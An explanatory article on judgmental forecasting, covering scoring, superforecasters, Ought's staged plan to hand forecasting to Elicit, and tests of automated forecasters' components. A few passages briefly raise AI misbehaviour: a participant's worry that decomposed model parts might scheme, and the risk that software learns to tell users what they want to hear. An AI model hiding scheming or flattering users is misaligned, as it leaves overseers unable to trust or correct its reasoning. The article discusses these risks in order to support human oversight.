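# Automating judgmental forecasting: whether AI can do it, and what a gradual handover from people to machines involves

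## What judgmental forecasting is and how it is scored

Judgmental forecasting means estimating the probabilities of future events by reasoning from mixed evidence, such as news reports, past cases and expert opinion, when there is too little data for a statistical model. Intelligence analysts use it to estimate the chance of a war, companies use it to predict a rival's next move, and thousands of volunteers have practised it in tournaments. Good forecasters are scarce and the work takes time, so researchers have tried to have computer programs do it. This raises the questions of how accurate the programs are and whether a person can oversee their reasoning by checking parts of it when there is too much to check in full.

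### Judgment and statistics

A statistical forecast extends a pattern found in many similar past observations. ARIMA models, the classical example, predict the next value of a series from its recent values and the model's recent errors. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, 2026) still describes them as strong baselines for numerical series that need little computation.

Forecasters rely on judgment where no such record exists. Ought, the research group that in 2020 proposed automating judgmental forecasting in stages, contrasts two extremes. Google's algorithms predict the company's advertising revenue in thirty-second intervals, and one year of data gives them about a million intervals to learn from. No comparable data existed for the question of whether the US Supreme Court would overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had established a constitutional right to abortion,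 if President Trump nominated another justice. Alex Beal forecast this by splitting the question into smaller ones and answering them from his beliefs about Trump and the court.

Many practical questions need both methods. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a business that wants to know whether a property will gain value next year. It can fit a model to the prices of similar properties. Then a newspaper reports that a nearby building's foundation is shifting and the building has begun to tilt. A person can easily see that this will probably lower the price, but it is hard to turn the article into a number the model could use.

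*Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) cites John Stuart Mill and John Maynard Keynes among those who doubted that one-off events have probabilities. It contrasts their position with the view that every event is unique in some respect, so whether an event counts as one-off depends on the comparison group chosen. The paper also illustrates how using words instead of numbers can cause misunderstanding. In 1961 the US joint chiefs of staff put the chance that an invasion of Cuba would succeed at roughly 30%, but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy reportedly took this to mean a chance higher than 30%, and the landing at the Bay of Pigs failed.

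### A forecast worked through

Samotsvety is a group of forecasters with a strong tournament record. In March 2022, two weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the group estimated a Londoner's risk of dying in a nuclear explosion within the next month (Samotsvety, 2022).

The group first made the question precise by fixing the deadline at 10 April and writing down how the question would settle, which forecasters call resolution. If no weapon hit London, the answer would be zero. If one did, the answer would be the share of people in London whom it killed, reduced to account for the share of reasonable people who would have left at the first signs of escalation.

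The next step is to find a base rate, which is how often similar events have happened before. Russia and NATO have never fought a nuclear war, so the observed frequency is zero, which is too low as a forecast. One member, Nuño Sempere, used Laplace's rule, which gives an event that has not occurred in *n* years a yearly probability of 1/(*n* + 2). Counting from 1953, that is 1/71 a year, or about 0.12% a month. He halved this to 0.06% because the rule tends to overestimate. The group's combined figure was 0.067%.

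That figure was only the first of four parts into which the group split the question:

- the chance of nuclear war between NATO and Russia within the month (0.00067);
- the chance that a weapon hits central London, given such a war (0.18);
- the chance that an informed person fails to get out beforehand (0.25);
- the chance of dying if the bomb falls (0.78).

Multiplying them gives about 24 in a million. The calculation uses the product rule, under which the probability that several things all happen is the probability of the first times the probability of each later one given that the earlier ones have happened.

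The forecasters reached these numbers by weighing evidence and adjusting their estimates. They thought that each step of an escalation would offer chances to back down, and that an attack on a nuclear-armed country would invite heavier retaliation. Some commenters countered that London was a natural target for a strike on a country's leadership. An earlier analysis by Jacob Hilton, which split the question in much the same way, had produced an estimate about ten times higher. Because both analyses estimated the parts separately, the group could see that the analyses differed about fourfold on the chance of a nuclear exchange and about twofold on the chance of dying in London once one began.

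The published estimate of 24 in a million also depended on how the group combined the answers of eight forecasters, five of them its own members and three from outside. The group left out the highest and lowest answers. Including them lowers the estimate to 3.1 in a million, because one forecaster put the risk at one in ten billion and the averaging method gives such an extreme answer a lot of weight.

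By October the war had changed, and Samotsvety (2022) updated the forecast, dividing it into different steps. It put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon in Ukraine within a month at 5.3%, the chance that nuclear conflict would then spread beyond Ukraine at 2.5%, and the chance that London would then be hit at 14%. Multiplying these gives about a 0.02% chance of all three happening. This time the group published its rationales, the written explanations that accompany a forecast. One member wrote that forecasters had relied too much on base rates before the invasion, and that he did not want to repeat the mistake.

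The members also estimated the risk to London in October directly, without the split, and their combined estimate was 0.066%, more than three times the product. Part of the gap may be legitimate, because the product covers only one path. Under the law of total probability, an event's probability is the sum, over every separate way things could go, of the probability of that way times the probability of the event if it happens. A missile could also reach London without any earlier use in Ukraine, for instance after a false alarm, and one forecaster attributed nearly all of his risk to such cases. But noise could also explain much of the gap, since the direct estimates ranged from one in a hundred million to one in a hundred.

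Related forecasts must also follow simpler rules. For example, a candidate cannot be more likely to win by at least 5% of the vote than by at least 1% (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*).

### Scoring a forecast

Neither outcome can prove a forecast of 0.7 wrong, so forecasters measure how far the forecast was from what happened. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.3² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.7² = 0.49 if it does not. Answering 0.5 to every question scores 0.25. An older version adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, so results from different studies are comparable only on the same scale.

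Squaring the error means that forecasters minimize their expected penalty by stating the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70% chance, stating 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, while stating 0.9 gives 0.25. Statisticians call a rule with this property proper, and not every plausible rule has it. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the scoring guide of a large forecasting platform, gives the example of a rule whose score is the probability placed on what happened, where higher is better. When the question is whether a fair die will show a six, the true answer of 17% scores 0.72 on average and a false 5% scores 0.80.

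Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, found that volunteers were well calibrated except at the extreme. When volunteers said they were 100% certain early in the period a question was open, they were right only about 70% of the time.

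A low Brier score requires both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. If a third of all questions end in "yes", a person who answers 0.33 every time is perfectly calibrated but scores about 0.22, hardly better than the 0.25 that a constant answer of 0.5 gets on any set of questions. A forecaster who gives 0.8 to half the questions and 0.2 to the rest, and is right about both frequencies, scores 0.16.

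Contests between people and machines often use a head-to-head score, which compares two forecasts of the same event. Metaculus computes it as 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two sides' probabilities for the actual outcome. If the bots (automated entrants) give an event a probability of 0.8, the platform's paid Pro forecasters give it 0.7 and the event happens, the bots score 100 × ln(0.8/0.7), or about 13.4 points. If it does not happen, they score 100 × ln(0.2/0.3), or about −40.5. The logarithm heavily penalizes confident errors. Metaculus calculates that moving from 99% to 99.9% improves the underlying log score by 0.009 when the forecaster is right and worsens it by 2.3 when the forecaster is wrong.

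### Why one outcome says little

On 1 September 2011 the organizers of a forecasting tournament asked whether a lethal confrontation involving government forces would take place in the South or East China Sea by the end of the year. The best forecasters started near 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their estimates as weeks passed without one. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death after being caught fishing illegally. Mellers and colleagues report that trained teams did worse on this question than untrained people working alone, but clearly better across all questions.

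Such reversals are common over a few questions and rare over many. Suppose every event in a series has a true probability of 0.7, and one forecaster always answers 0.7 while another always answers 0.9. The overconfident forecaster is worse on average but scores better on any single question when the event happens, which is 70% of the time. The overconfident forecaster is still ahead in about 15% of cases after ten independent questions, and in about 1% after a hundred.

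Real contests are harder to interpret because the better forecaster's edge may be smaller and because questions overlap. One surprise in a war, for example, can settle several of them. In the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament, the bot and Pro teams answered the same 99 questions, yet the 95% confidence interval around their average head-to-head score was more than seven points wide.

### The ACE tournament and the superforecasters

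The evidence that forecasting is a skill comes largely from Aggregative Contingent Estimation (ACE), a programme funded from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Five university-based teams competed to produce the most accurate probabilities for events such as elections, pandemics and border clashes. The Good Judgment Project won in each of the four years. Its thousands of volunteers made over a million forecasts on about 500 questions. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 424,764 written rationales from these volunteers, which researchers still use to study good reasoning.

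After the first season, the project selected its most accurate 2%, sixty people with five from each experimental group. It named them superforecasters and placed them in five teams of twelve. Their scores did not move back toward the average in the second season, as they would have if the sixty had merely been lucky. In the middle weeks of the period a question was open, superforecasters had a Brier score of about 0.10, compared with 0.14 for ordinary teams trained in probability (both on the scale where always forecasting 0.5 scores 0.25).

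The superforecasters now worked together and tried harder, so talent explains only part of that lead. They averaged 7.8 forecasts per question, compared with 1.8 for all participants. Across the whole project, how often people updated their forecasts was the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy. A training module of about 45 minutes also improved scores for the rest of the season. Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project, teaches much the same routine that Samotsvety followed: break the problem up, ask how often similar things happen, update on news, and review successes as well as failures, because a successful forecast may have come from two errors that cancelled out.

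### Language models and scaffolds

The programs that now attempt this work depend on language models. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to compute which piece of text is likely to come next, and it writes by doing this repeatedly. Further training enables it to answer questions and follow instructions. By itself, it has no information about events after its training text ends.

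A scaffold is ordinary software, built around the model, that makes up for this. It runs searches, passes the results to the model, prompts it to reason in a set order and combines several answers into one. The model and scaffold together make an automated forecaster, a system that takes a question and returns a probability without human help.

The bots that Metaculus runs as a baseline are about as simple as forecasting systems get. The software searches the internet and puts the findings into a prompt (the written instructions to the model), which is about thirty lines long. The model has to state the time left, the outcome if nothing changes, one scenario that ends in "no" and one that ends in "yes", and then a probability. The software repeats this five times and combines the answers.

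The AIA Forecaster, which Alur and colleagues built at the investment firm Bridgewater, has a more elaborate scaffold. Several copies of the model research the question separately, each choosing its next search based on what the last one found. Another copy, the supervisor, reads all their reasoning, looks for disagreements and runs further searches to resolve them. A statistical correction then moves the result away from 0.5, because the models' forecasts tend to be too close to it. Yuan and colleagues, some of them from the same firm, now consider such systems competitive with expert human forecasters.

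## The 2020 proposal for handing forecasting over in stages

In October 2020, a few months after OpenAI released the language model GPT-3, Ought, then a non-profit, proposed automating forecasting in stages. People would first record their own forecasts in its tool Elicit, and software would then take over the thinking one part at a time. Ought also saw forecasting as a test of whether people can safely delegate difficult thinking in general.

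The proposal also had a practical motive. Many decisions involve two forecasts. A company deciding whether to spend $10 million on advertisements, for example, needs to estimate its revenue with and without them. Trained forecasters cost too much to consult on most such decisions. Ought wanted questions such as "Will this project launch on time?" to become as easy to answer as questions about next week's weather.

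### What the user and the software do at each stage

In the first stage, the user does the thinking and Elicit handles the workflow. Many forecasts concern a quantity or a date, so they need a probability distribution, which spreads the total probability over the possible values. Few people can write one down directly. Elicit let users enter bins (ranges of values, each with a probability) or percentiles (for example, the date by which they think the event has a 25% chance of happening). The bins could overlap or contradict each other. Elicit fitted a consistent curve as close as possible to these entries, drew it, and listed other beliefs that it implied.

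Ngo (2020), who worked on Elicit, demonstrated it on the question of whether to take a master's degree. She first narrowed this to a measurable question, how many job offers a student would get from ten preferred companies. In her example, earlier graduates had received between one and three offers on average, so she started with that range. She put more probability on one to two offers because the pandemic had hurt the economy, and some on three to four in case the student switched to a more employable subject. Elicit smoothed the curve and reported a median of 1.8. That seemed low to her, so she adjusted the bins until the median reached 2. A friend who expected two to six offers could enter a second curve, and Elicit would show where the two curves differed most and propose a bet.

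At this stage, feedback goes mainly from the software to the user, who sees what their separate beliefs add up to and can revise them. After a question resolves, forecasters who saved earlier versions and notes can also find out whether a bad forecast came from missing a consideration or from giving one too much weight.

In the second stage the software makes suggestions and the user accepts or rejects them. Ought listed many kinds:

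- turning a vague question into one that events can settle;
- finding base rates, data and similar questions on other platforms;
- naming factors or sub-questions that the user has left out;
- pointing out beliefs that contradict each other;
- converting a phrase such as "Most likely above 50" into a distribution, after working out what that user tends to mean by it;
- and eventually proposing a complete decomposition, meaning a full set of sub-questions whose answers combine into one forecast.

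At this stage, Elicit would offer users suggestions, learn from their verdicts and imitate the reasoning steps they had recorded. A public thread in which people forecast when advanced AI would arrive gave an idea of what such records might look like. Many participants had built their own structure from scratch, and *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* proposed offering them shared structures instead. This would save repeated work, show which assumptions people disagreed about and supply data for automating the reasoning.

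Ought began work on this stage within two months. *Beta test GPT-3 based research assistant* (jungofthewon, 2020) invited forecasters to try features that searched for think-tank publications, datasets and existing forecasting questions, or split a vague query into concrete ones. Users could add their own features without writing code, by giving GPT-3 a few examples of the task.

In the third stage, the software does most of the reasoning, and the user mainly oversees it and gives feedback. The user can open and evaluate any part of the reasoning, even when the whole process from evidence to conclusion is too hard to judge. Ought (2020) expected a tool developed alongside one person's corrections to reason the way that person wanted, and gave this as the purpose of collecting feedback continuously.

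### *Roe v. Wade* through the three stages

Ought used Alex Beal's forecast about *Roe v. Wade* as its example of the reasoning it most wanted to support. The question had become urgent in September 2020, when Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg died. Hurley (2020), in *Trump-appointed justice could signal major Supreme Court shift on abortion*, reported that her replacement would give the court a 6–3 conservative majority, and that the court could restrict abortion without overturning *Roe*. The version of the forecast below uses illustrative numbers, not Beal's.

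In the first stage, the user sets a deadline, the end of 2028, and splits the question into parts herself. She gives an 80% chance that a suitable case reaches the court in time, a 50% chance that the court then reconsiders *Roe* itself instead of ruling on narrower grounds, and a 60% chance that, if it does, a majority overturns *Roe*. The product is 24%. Elicit keeps the number and her reasons for each part so she can return to them when the news changes.

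In the second stage, the software looks for considerations she has missed. For example, a search could have found an April 2020 blog post, *The Pro-Choice, Progressive Argument for the Court Overturning Roe and Casey*. It reports that most legal scholars expected the court to move in two steps, first weakening *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, the later ruling that had replaced *Roe* as the governing law on abortion, and then overturning it. She gave a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) to a narrower ruling but didn't allow for a later case taking the second step. If she now thinks that this would happen by 2028 in 40% of those situations, the second route adds 16 percentage points and her forecast rises to 40%.

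The software could also compare this forecast with her others. Suppose she had earlier given a 30% chance that states would be free to ban abortion by 2028. Overturning *Roe* would give them that freedom, so it cannot be more likely than their having it, and she would have to change one of the two forecasts.

In the third stage, the software produces the whole structure, with sources and probabilities, and she checks the parts she knows something about. The blog post names Chief Justice John Roberts as the conservative whose vote was most in doubt. If the software's 60% depends heavily on Roberts, she can object that a 6–3 majority does not need him, and correct that number without judging the rest. She would find it harder to notice a missing route, because it would not appear on the screen.

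The court overturned *Roe* on 24 June 2022 with five votes, not including Roberts's. *Mantic Monday 5/9/22* (2022) reports that the Metaculus forecast of this happening by 2028 had risen from 70% to 95% after a draft of the ruling leaked in May. Accepting the suggested route would have cut the imaginary user's squared error from 0.58 to 0.36. But the court acted in one step, so scoring the outcome would reward the suggestion even though the court never took that route. Judging whether the suggestion was reasonable in 2020 requires looking at the reasoning.

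### Why Ought wanted to go gradually

Ought thought that neither of the two established ways to train a model would be enough. Imitation learning trains a model to reproduce examples of human work, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-3 on text. Ought expected that a model trained this way would not get far beyond the people it copied. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for success, so the model can in principle surpass the people it learned from, as the Go program AlphaGo did. This works for Go because a game soon ends in a win or a loss, but a forecast about 2050 produces no result to learn from for decades. In 2022 Ought said that policy decisions and theoretical research also lack usable outcomes.

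Exceeding human performance would therefore require combining these methods with unproven ones. Ought named factored cognition, which divides a problem into pieces small enough to solve separately, and debate between AI systems. Elicit would meanwhile gather examples for these methods, since people who write down their sub-questions and reasons show the steps of a forecast as well as the final number. Ngo described the approach as incremental. Elicit would help people reason from the start, and Ought could add better models as they appeared.

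The other reason for a gradual handover was supervision. In an August 2022 question-and-answer session, Ought gave an example from medical research. A user asks whether a trial was double-blind, meaning that neither the participants nor the researchers knew who was receiving the treatment. The system splits this into separate questions about the participants and the researchers, then into whether there was a placebo, and finally into whether a single paragraph mentions one. It returns the answer with a confidence level and the relevant words from the text, so anyone who can read the paragraph can check it.

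Forecasts are harder to break down into questions that a user can check. A user can usually look up the answer to the smallest question about a published trial in the paper, but the smallest question about *Roe* may be how likely five justices are to vote a certain way. A user can check the evidence behind a figure of 60%, but getting from that evidence to the figure still takes judgment, and splitting that step further leaves smaller steps that also take judgment.

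A participant in the same session raised another difficulty, that the parts might be untrustworthy. Ought replied that its parts would use smaller models on narrower tasks, which would leave less room for hidden scheming and make it easier to collect feedback and look for failures. It also said it worried that it might apply decomposition where it did not help. Ought's plan that year for its tool, *Elicit*, lists the accumulation of small errors as a problem to solve. For example, if a chain has ten steps, and each is right 95% of the time independently of the others, all ten are right only about 60% of the time.

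### Assumptions that evidence can test

Ought presented much of this as what it expected to happen, since in 2020 there was little to test it on. The proposal depends on at least six assumptions that could be false.

| Assumption | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Models that imitate human reasoning will not forecast much better than people. | Models without any training on outcomes clearly beat the best human forecasters. |
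| Outcomes arrive too slowly to train a forecaster on. | Training on questions that have already resolved improves forecasts, including those about the distant future. |
| Splitting a question gives a forecast at least as good as answering it directly. | Direct answers score better on the same questions. |
| People can judge parts of an argument when they cannot judge the whole. | Reviewers pass faulty parts, or approve every part of an argument whose conclusion is wrong. |
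| Suggestions improve the user's forecast. | Users do no better with them, or accept bad suggestions as readily as good ones. |
| Users' feedback improves the software's reasoning. | The software picks up its users' mistakes, or learns to propose what they like to hear. |

These assumptions can fail separately. If training on outcomes works well for questions that resolve within a few months, machines would not need human reasoning steps to become accurate on those questions, and Ought's argument about training would be much weaker. The argument about oversight would still hold, because people would have to decide whether to believe the same machine's forecasts about 2050 without any record of accuracy on forecasts that far ahead.

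The fourth assumption matters most in the third stage. In the first two stages, a user who cannot evaluate a suggestion can ignore it and forecast unaided. In the third, the software does most of the reasoning, so the user's protection against a bad forecast is the ability to find the faulty steps in that reasoning.

### Two early cases of delegation

Ought studied how forecasters worked to find out which parts of the work software could take over. In 2020 it interviewed Pablo Stafforini, then 14th in the Metaculus rankings, who had automated much of his own routine. He got an email alert for each new question. A script then copied the question's title and dates into a task list and scheduled a set number of reviews before its deadline. Every evening he worked through the day's list, five to ten questions at a few minutes each. On the day he showed Ought, he had spent 52 minutes on about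 ten questions.

Stafforini compared this to blitz chess. He first considered how far to defer to the community forecast, the combined prediction of other Metaculus users, and he often deferred almost completely because he had no time for research that would justify disagreeing. Otherwise he looked for a quick starting estimate, frequently with Laplace's rule, read the comments for models that others had posted, and ran any obvious search. One question was how many seats the Greens would win in an Australian regional election. Knowing nothing about the politics there, he looked up the party's previous vote share (10.3%), checked how its popularity had changed since, and spread his probability over one to five seats.

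He used Elicit to copy the community's curve when he wanted to defer to it, and to remove dates that had already passed. He was most interested in using it to combine several overlapping intuitions about when something would happen into one coherent distribution, which he could not easily do with other tools. He valued the dated notes most among his own system's features, because he usually forgot why he had chosen a number. He expected the system to save him time more than to make him more accurate.

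Software had taken over his scheduling, record-keeping and arithmetic, all of which belong to the first stage. He had also handed over a good deal of judgment, but to other people. Deferring to a crowd makes sense if the forecaster has some idea of how reliable it is, and the same would apply to deferring to a machine. But when forecasters copy one another, the community forecast contains little new information.

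In its "Delegate a forecast" trial, Ought had its own staff do the job that a machine would later do. Until 3 August 2020, anyone could post a question about a quantity or date, and Amanda Ngo and Eli Lifland would spend up to an hour on it and answer with a probability distribution. Ought's aims, none of which concerned accuracy, were to learn which forecasts people would hand to a third party, whether a distribution conveys more than text, whether exchanging distributions reveals hidden disagreements, and what is lost when a natural question is made precise.

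One participant asked in what year OpenAI's total revenue from paid access to its models would reach $100 million, assuming it ever did. The forecaster split the question into several others, explained the reasoning and gave a median of 17 April 2022. The forecaster added that this might be a little late, that they were not very certain where in the range 2021 to 2024 the date would fall, and that the participant could draw a competing curve. The participant had also suggested estimating separately whether revenue would ever reach that level, which the original question assumed.

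The exchange resembles a small version of the third stage. Someone else did the research and reasoning, and the person asking received a number broken into parts they could challenge. People were evidently willing to hand a forecast over to someone else when all it took was a comment on a forum. Oversight would require the person asking to recognize a weak part, and the exchange doesn't show whether they could have.

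### Why Elicit moved to literature review

Elicit was a forecasting tool only briefly. Its co-founders, Jungwon Byun and Andreas Stuhlmüller, explained why in a 2024 podcast interview, Latent Space's *Supervise the Process of AI Research*. The team had first considered literature review but expected many others to build such tools, so it chose geopolitical forecasting instead. After a few months of helping people turn beliefs into distributions, it concluded that the main obstacle to making interesting forecasts about important events was the research that had to come first, rather than the probabilities. GPT-3 could help with many kinds of research, so the team began to build a general research assistant.

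Ought gave the same reason for abandoning Ergo, its programming library for combining statistical models with human judgment. It said that for many questions, good forecasts were scarce because good research and reasoning were scarce, and that better forecasting software did not change that. Stafforini's routine is consistent with this explanation, since he deferred to the community mainly for lack of time to look things up.

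Ought chose the next step based on what users wanted. It told people almost nothing about Elicit on the sign-up page but asked why they had come, and they most often said they needed help with literature review. In 2022, Ought reported that about 30% of the researchers who signed up named this as their greatest need. Literature review also suited the original plan in some ways. Systematic reviews follow explicit written procedures, which gave the team steps to automate and results to compare with, and researchers tend to care how a conclusion was reached. Monthly users grew from about 1,500 in early 2022 to about 10,000 by August. Elicit became a separate company in 2023.

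In 2021 the team tried to generate whole decompositions with a feature in which GPT-3 proposed research questions and divided each one into sub-questions. Byun told Latent Space that it did not work and was "kind of overwhelming". GPT-3 also had trouble with simpler steps. When it was given a paper's full abstract and only had to summarize what the abstract said about a question, it sometimes invented claims. A first round of additional training made the summaries more relevant but made the invention problem worse, and the team needed several rounds with better data to reduce it.

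By June 2026 the founders still aimed for trustworthy reasoning but had changed their minds about how to check it. In another podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Radically Better Reasoning*, Stuhlmüller said that current models were still too easily swayed when they stated probabilities. Asked how likely a clinical trial is to fail, a model might answer 30%, then change its answer in response to almost any consideration the user raises. An expert would more often reply that the estimate already allowed for it. This is a problem for both the second and third stages, because a model that accepts every correction makes even a user's mistaken feedback look useful.

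Around 2021, Ought built a tool to display every step of a language model's work. Byun learned from it that going through the steps in order was a slow way to find errors, and that it became less practical as the records grew longer. She expected people to spend more of their time evaluating what machines produce, but by other methods, such as changing an input to see how much the conclusion changes. Stuhlmüller suggested breaking the same problem down in different ways to see whether the answers agree.

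## How automated forecasters are built: component tests and training experiments

Automated forecasters now do the research and reasoning that GPT-3 could not do in 2020, and they leave a written record of it. Their builders mostly chose components that improved accuracy, and only a few designs also aim to make the record easy to check. Some builders have trained the model itself by rewarding forecasts that came close to what happened, but Ought thought this method was of little use for distant events.

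### One question, step by step

Alur and colleagues asked the AIA Forecaster's model whether the swimmer César Cielo would still hold the world record for 50 metres freestyle in a 50-metre pool on 20 August 2024. The model could use only information from before 21 July. They published part of its reasoning for one answer, a probability of 97%. The searches and the other answers below are illustrative.

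The software gives ten copies of the model the question and a search tool, but no list of sub-questions, and each copy works separately. One copy might look up the record, learn that Cielo set it in 2009, check which competitions take place before 20 August, find the Paris Olympics, and search for the best times of this year's swimmers. Researchers call this agentic search. In the simpler, older method, the model writes a few queries at the start and the software returns all the results at once.

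In tests, the software filters out search results from the main prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so that the model cannot copy the market's price as its forecast. In tests on past events, it also filters out web pages known to reveal what happened after the cutoff date.

Each copy then writes its reasoning and a probability. The published reasoning began with a base rate: the record had stood for 14 years, which suggested a chance of about 0.13% that it would fall in any given week. Because swimmers break most records at major competitions, the model then put the chance that the record would stand at 98%, and subtracted one more percentage point for unknown risks. Suppose that nine copies answer 97% and the tenth answers 10%, because it found a faster time and concluded that the record had already fallen. The average is 88.3%.

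The supervisor then looks for disagreements that a search could settle. Here it might find that the faster time came from a 25-metre pool, which has its own records. It then gives a new probability and rates its confidence that the change goes in the right direction. If its confidence is high, the new number replaces the average; otherwise the software keeps the average. Suppose the supervisor answers 97% with high confidence.

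The last step, the correction away from 0.5, uses a formula called Platt scaling:

corrected probability = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ)

The AIA Forecaster sets *a* to the square root of 3, which raises the odds to the power of about 1.73. A probability of 97%, or odds of about 32 to 1, becomes 99.8%, or about 412 to 1. The formula turns 60% into 67% and 30% into 19%, and leaves 50% unchanged. Cielo kept his record, so the correction improved this forecast.

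### Where a person could step in

A person could intervene at several of these points by rewording the question, adding a source that the searches missed, or reading the ten rationales. A reviewer's time is probably best spent on the supervisor's list of disagreements, because it shows which claims the answer depends on. In the example, a reviewer who knows about swimming could resolve the disagreement in seconds. But the list includes only points on which the copies differ, so it would have omitted the Olympics if all ten had overlooked them.

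Averaging and Platt scaling add no reasons for a reviewer to examine. None of the ten rationales contains an argument for 88.3%, and a reader who accepts the argument for 97% still has no explanation for 99.8%. The reason for the correction is that the models tend to answer too close to 50%, which a reviewer can test against past forecasts but can't find in the reasoning about Cielo.

Alur and colleagues' examples of excessive caution show why this matters. One is the swimming record, where some caution was reasonable because the Olympics fell within the period. The other is a question about whether an index of US corporate bonds would rise over a month. The model found that such indexes had risen in about 61% of months and answered 60%. The index rose, but this doesn't show that 60% was too low. Platt scaling would have changed the forecast to 67%, which improves the expected Brier score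 only if such events happen more than about 63% of the time.

Readers of the AIA Forecaster's record have to work out from long passages of text when and why an estimate changed. Kevin Murphy's Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, described in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), records this explicitly. At each step, the model chooses its next action, such as a search, and in the same output updates a structured record of its current beliefs, including a probability. It must also explain each update. In a simplified example, the probability after the first search is 0.40, with a note that the page contradicted the initial assessment.

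Such a record lets a reader check one update at a time. Under Bayes' rule, the new odds are the old odds multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is if the answer is "yes" than if it is "no". If a search moves the probability of "yes" from 0.60 to 0.40, the update implies that the page found was 2.25 times as likely to appear if the answer was "no". A reader who knows the subject can judge whether that is plausible. However, the system never calculates this ratio, and the paper states that "we are not actually doing Bayesian inference". The record fixes the form of each update but not how the model arrives at it.

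### What each part of the AIA Forecaster adds

Alur and colleagues removed or replaced parts of their system and scored the results on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark that draws its questions from prediction markets, forecasting platforms and public data.

| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| No search | 0.1230 |
| Three search queries chosen at the start | 0.1174 |
| Agentic search, one forecast | 0.1182 |
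| Agentic search, average of ten forecasts | 0.1140 |
| Ten forecasts merged by a model that cannot search | 0.1168 |
| Ten forecasts with a supervisor that can search | 0.1125 |
| Average of ten forecasts, then Platt scaling | 0.1076 |

Search made the largest difference here, and it mattered far more on recent events than on the ForecastBench questions, which dated from July 2024. In August 2025 the team ran the system on open prediction markets, 64 of which closed within days. On these it scored 0.10 with search and 0.36 without, the latter worse than answering 50% every time. The model's knowledge was more than a year out of date by then.

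Earlier studies found that search did not help, partly because they used simple search methods and partly because some gave the model the market price, which already reflects much of the news. On the 76 ForecastBench questions that came from markets, a model that did not search scored 0.116 without the price and 0.103 with it. The price alone did better, at 0.096, and agentic search without the price did better still, at 0.085.

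Web search can also make forecasts worse. In *TimeSeek*, Shastri, Mostafa and Lee had ten models forecast 150 markets at five points between opening and closing. Search improved every model's overall score but worsened forecasts in 12% of the combinations of model and time point.

Averaging forecasts helps because the squared error of the average equals the average squared error of the separate forecasts minus their variance, a measure of how spread out they are. If two forecasts put an event's probability at 0.6 and 0.8 and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, or 0.10 on average. The combined forecast of 0.7 has a squared error of 0.09, which is lower by the variance of 0.01. Averaging therefore can't do worse, on average, than picking one of the forecasts at random, and it helps more the more they differ. In the AIA tests, most of the gain came from the first five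 forecasts.

It was much harder to improve on the average by having a model judge the ten forecasts. A model that read them and wrote its own answer did worse than the plain average because it gave too much weight to outliers. Asking a model to pick the best of the ten was worse still, at 0.1191. The supervisor beat the average only when it could look things up and the software ignored its less confident changes. Human reviewers may also be less accurate when they read several arguments and choose the most convincing one than when they average the conclusions.

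Platt scaling lowered the score by 0.0064, about four times as much as the supervisor did. The published figures do not show how much the supervisor adds to Platt scaling, because the full system, which uses both, also scores 0.1076.

When Alur and colleagues applied the same formula to the median forecasts of superforecasters, those improved too, and the best value of *a* for them was 1.72. This suggests that excess caution is not peculiar to language models, although the correction is usually explained by the caution they learn in training. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that gives two reasons why combined forecasts may need to be more extreme: people compress the probability scale, and each forecaster holds only part of the evidence. If several people arrive at 70% from different evidence, the combined evidence may justify more than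 70%. This second reason applies less well to ten copies of one model that found the same articles.

The right amount of correction also depends on the questions. When the team fitted *a* to a different set of questions, the score on ForecastBench was 0.1104, better than no correction but worse than the fixed value.

### Prompts, search services and reasoning time

The Metaculus bot tournaments test bots on events that have not happened yet, so no bot can find the answer online. They measure accuracy with the peer score, which compares a bot's forecast with those of the other participants on the same question. A score of zero is average, and higher is better.

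In June 2025, Wilson, an engineer at the platform, tested software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and keeps the versions that produce the best forecasts. It clearly helped GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, moderately helped the larger GPT-4.1, and did not help DeepSeek-R1. The rewritten prompts also seemed to help other models from the same company, but not competitors' models.

The gain for GPT-4.1 did not carry over to predicting real events. The software had chosen prompts that brought the model close to the community forecast, which was easy to measure, and the new prompt beat the original on that measure. But in the live tournament of fall 2025, the new prompt scored worse, averaging 2.76 points per question compared with 4.71 for the original, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus's summary of eleven of its analyses.

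Metaculus's tests of search services gave less clear results than the AIA tests, where one provider beat the other whichever way the model searched. In spring 2026, Metaculus ran eleven bots that used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search arrangements. The best averaged 3.47 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.04 to 8.99. The runner-up, AskNews, averaged 3.23, and its interval overlapped even with that of the bot that did no research. This is probably because 297 questions are too few to detect the differences between arrangements on a fairly weak model, rather than because research made no difference. No service stayed ahead across three seasons of such tests.

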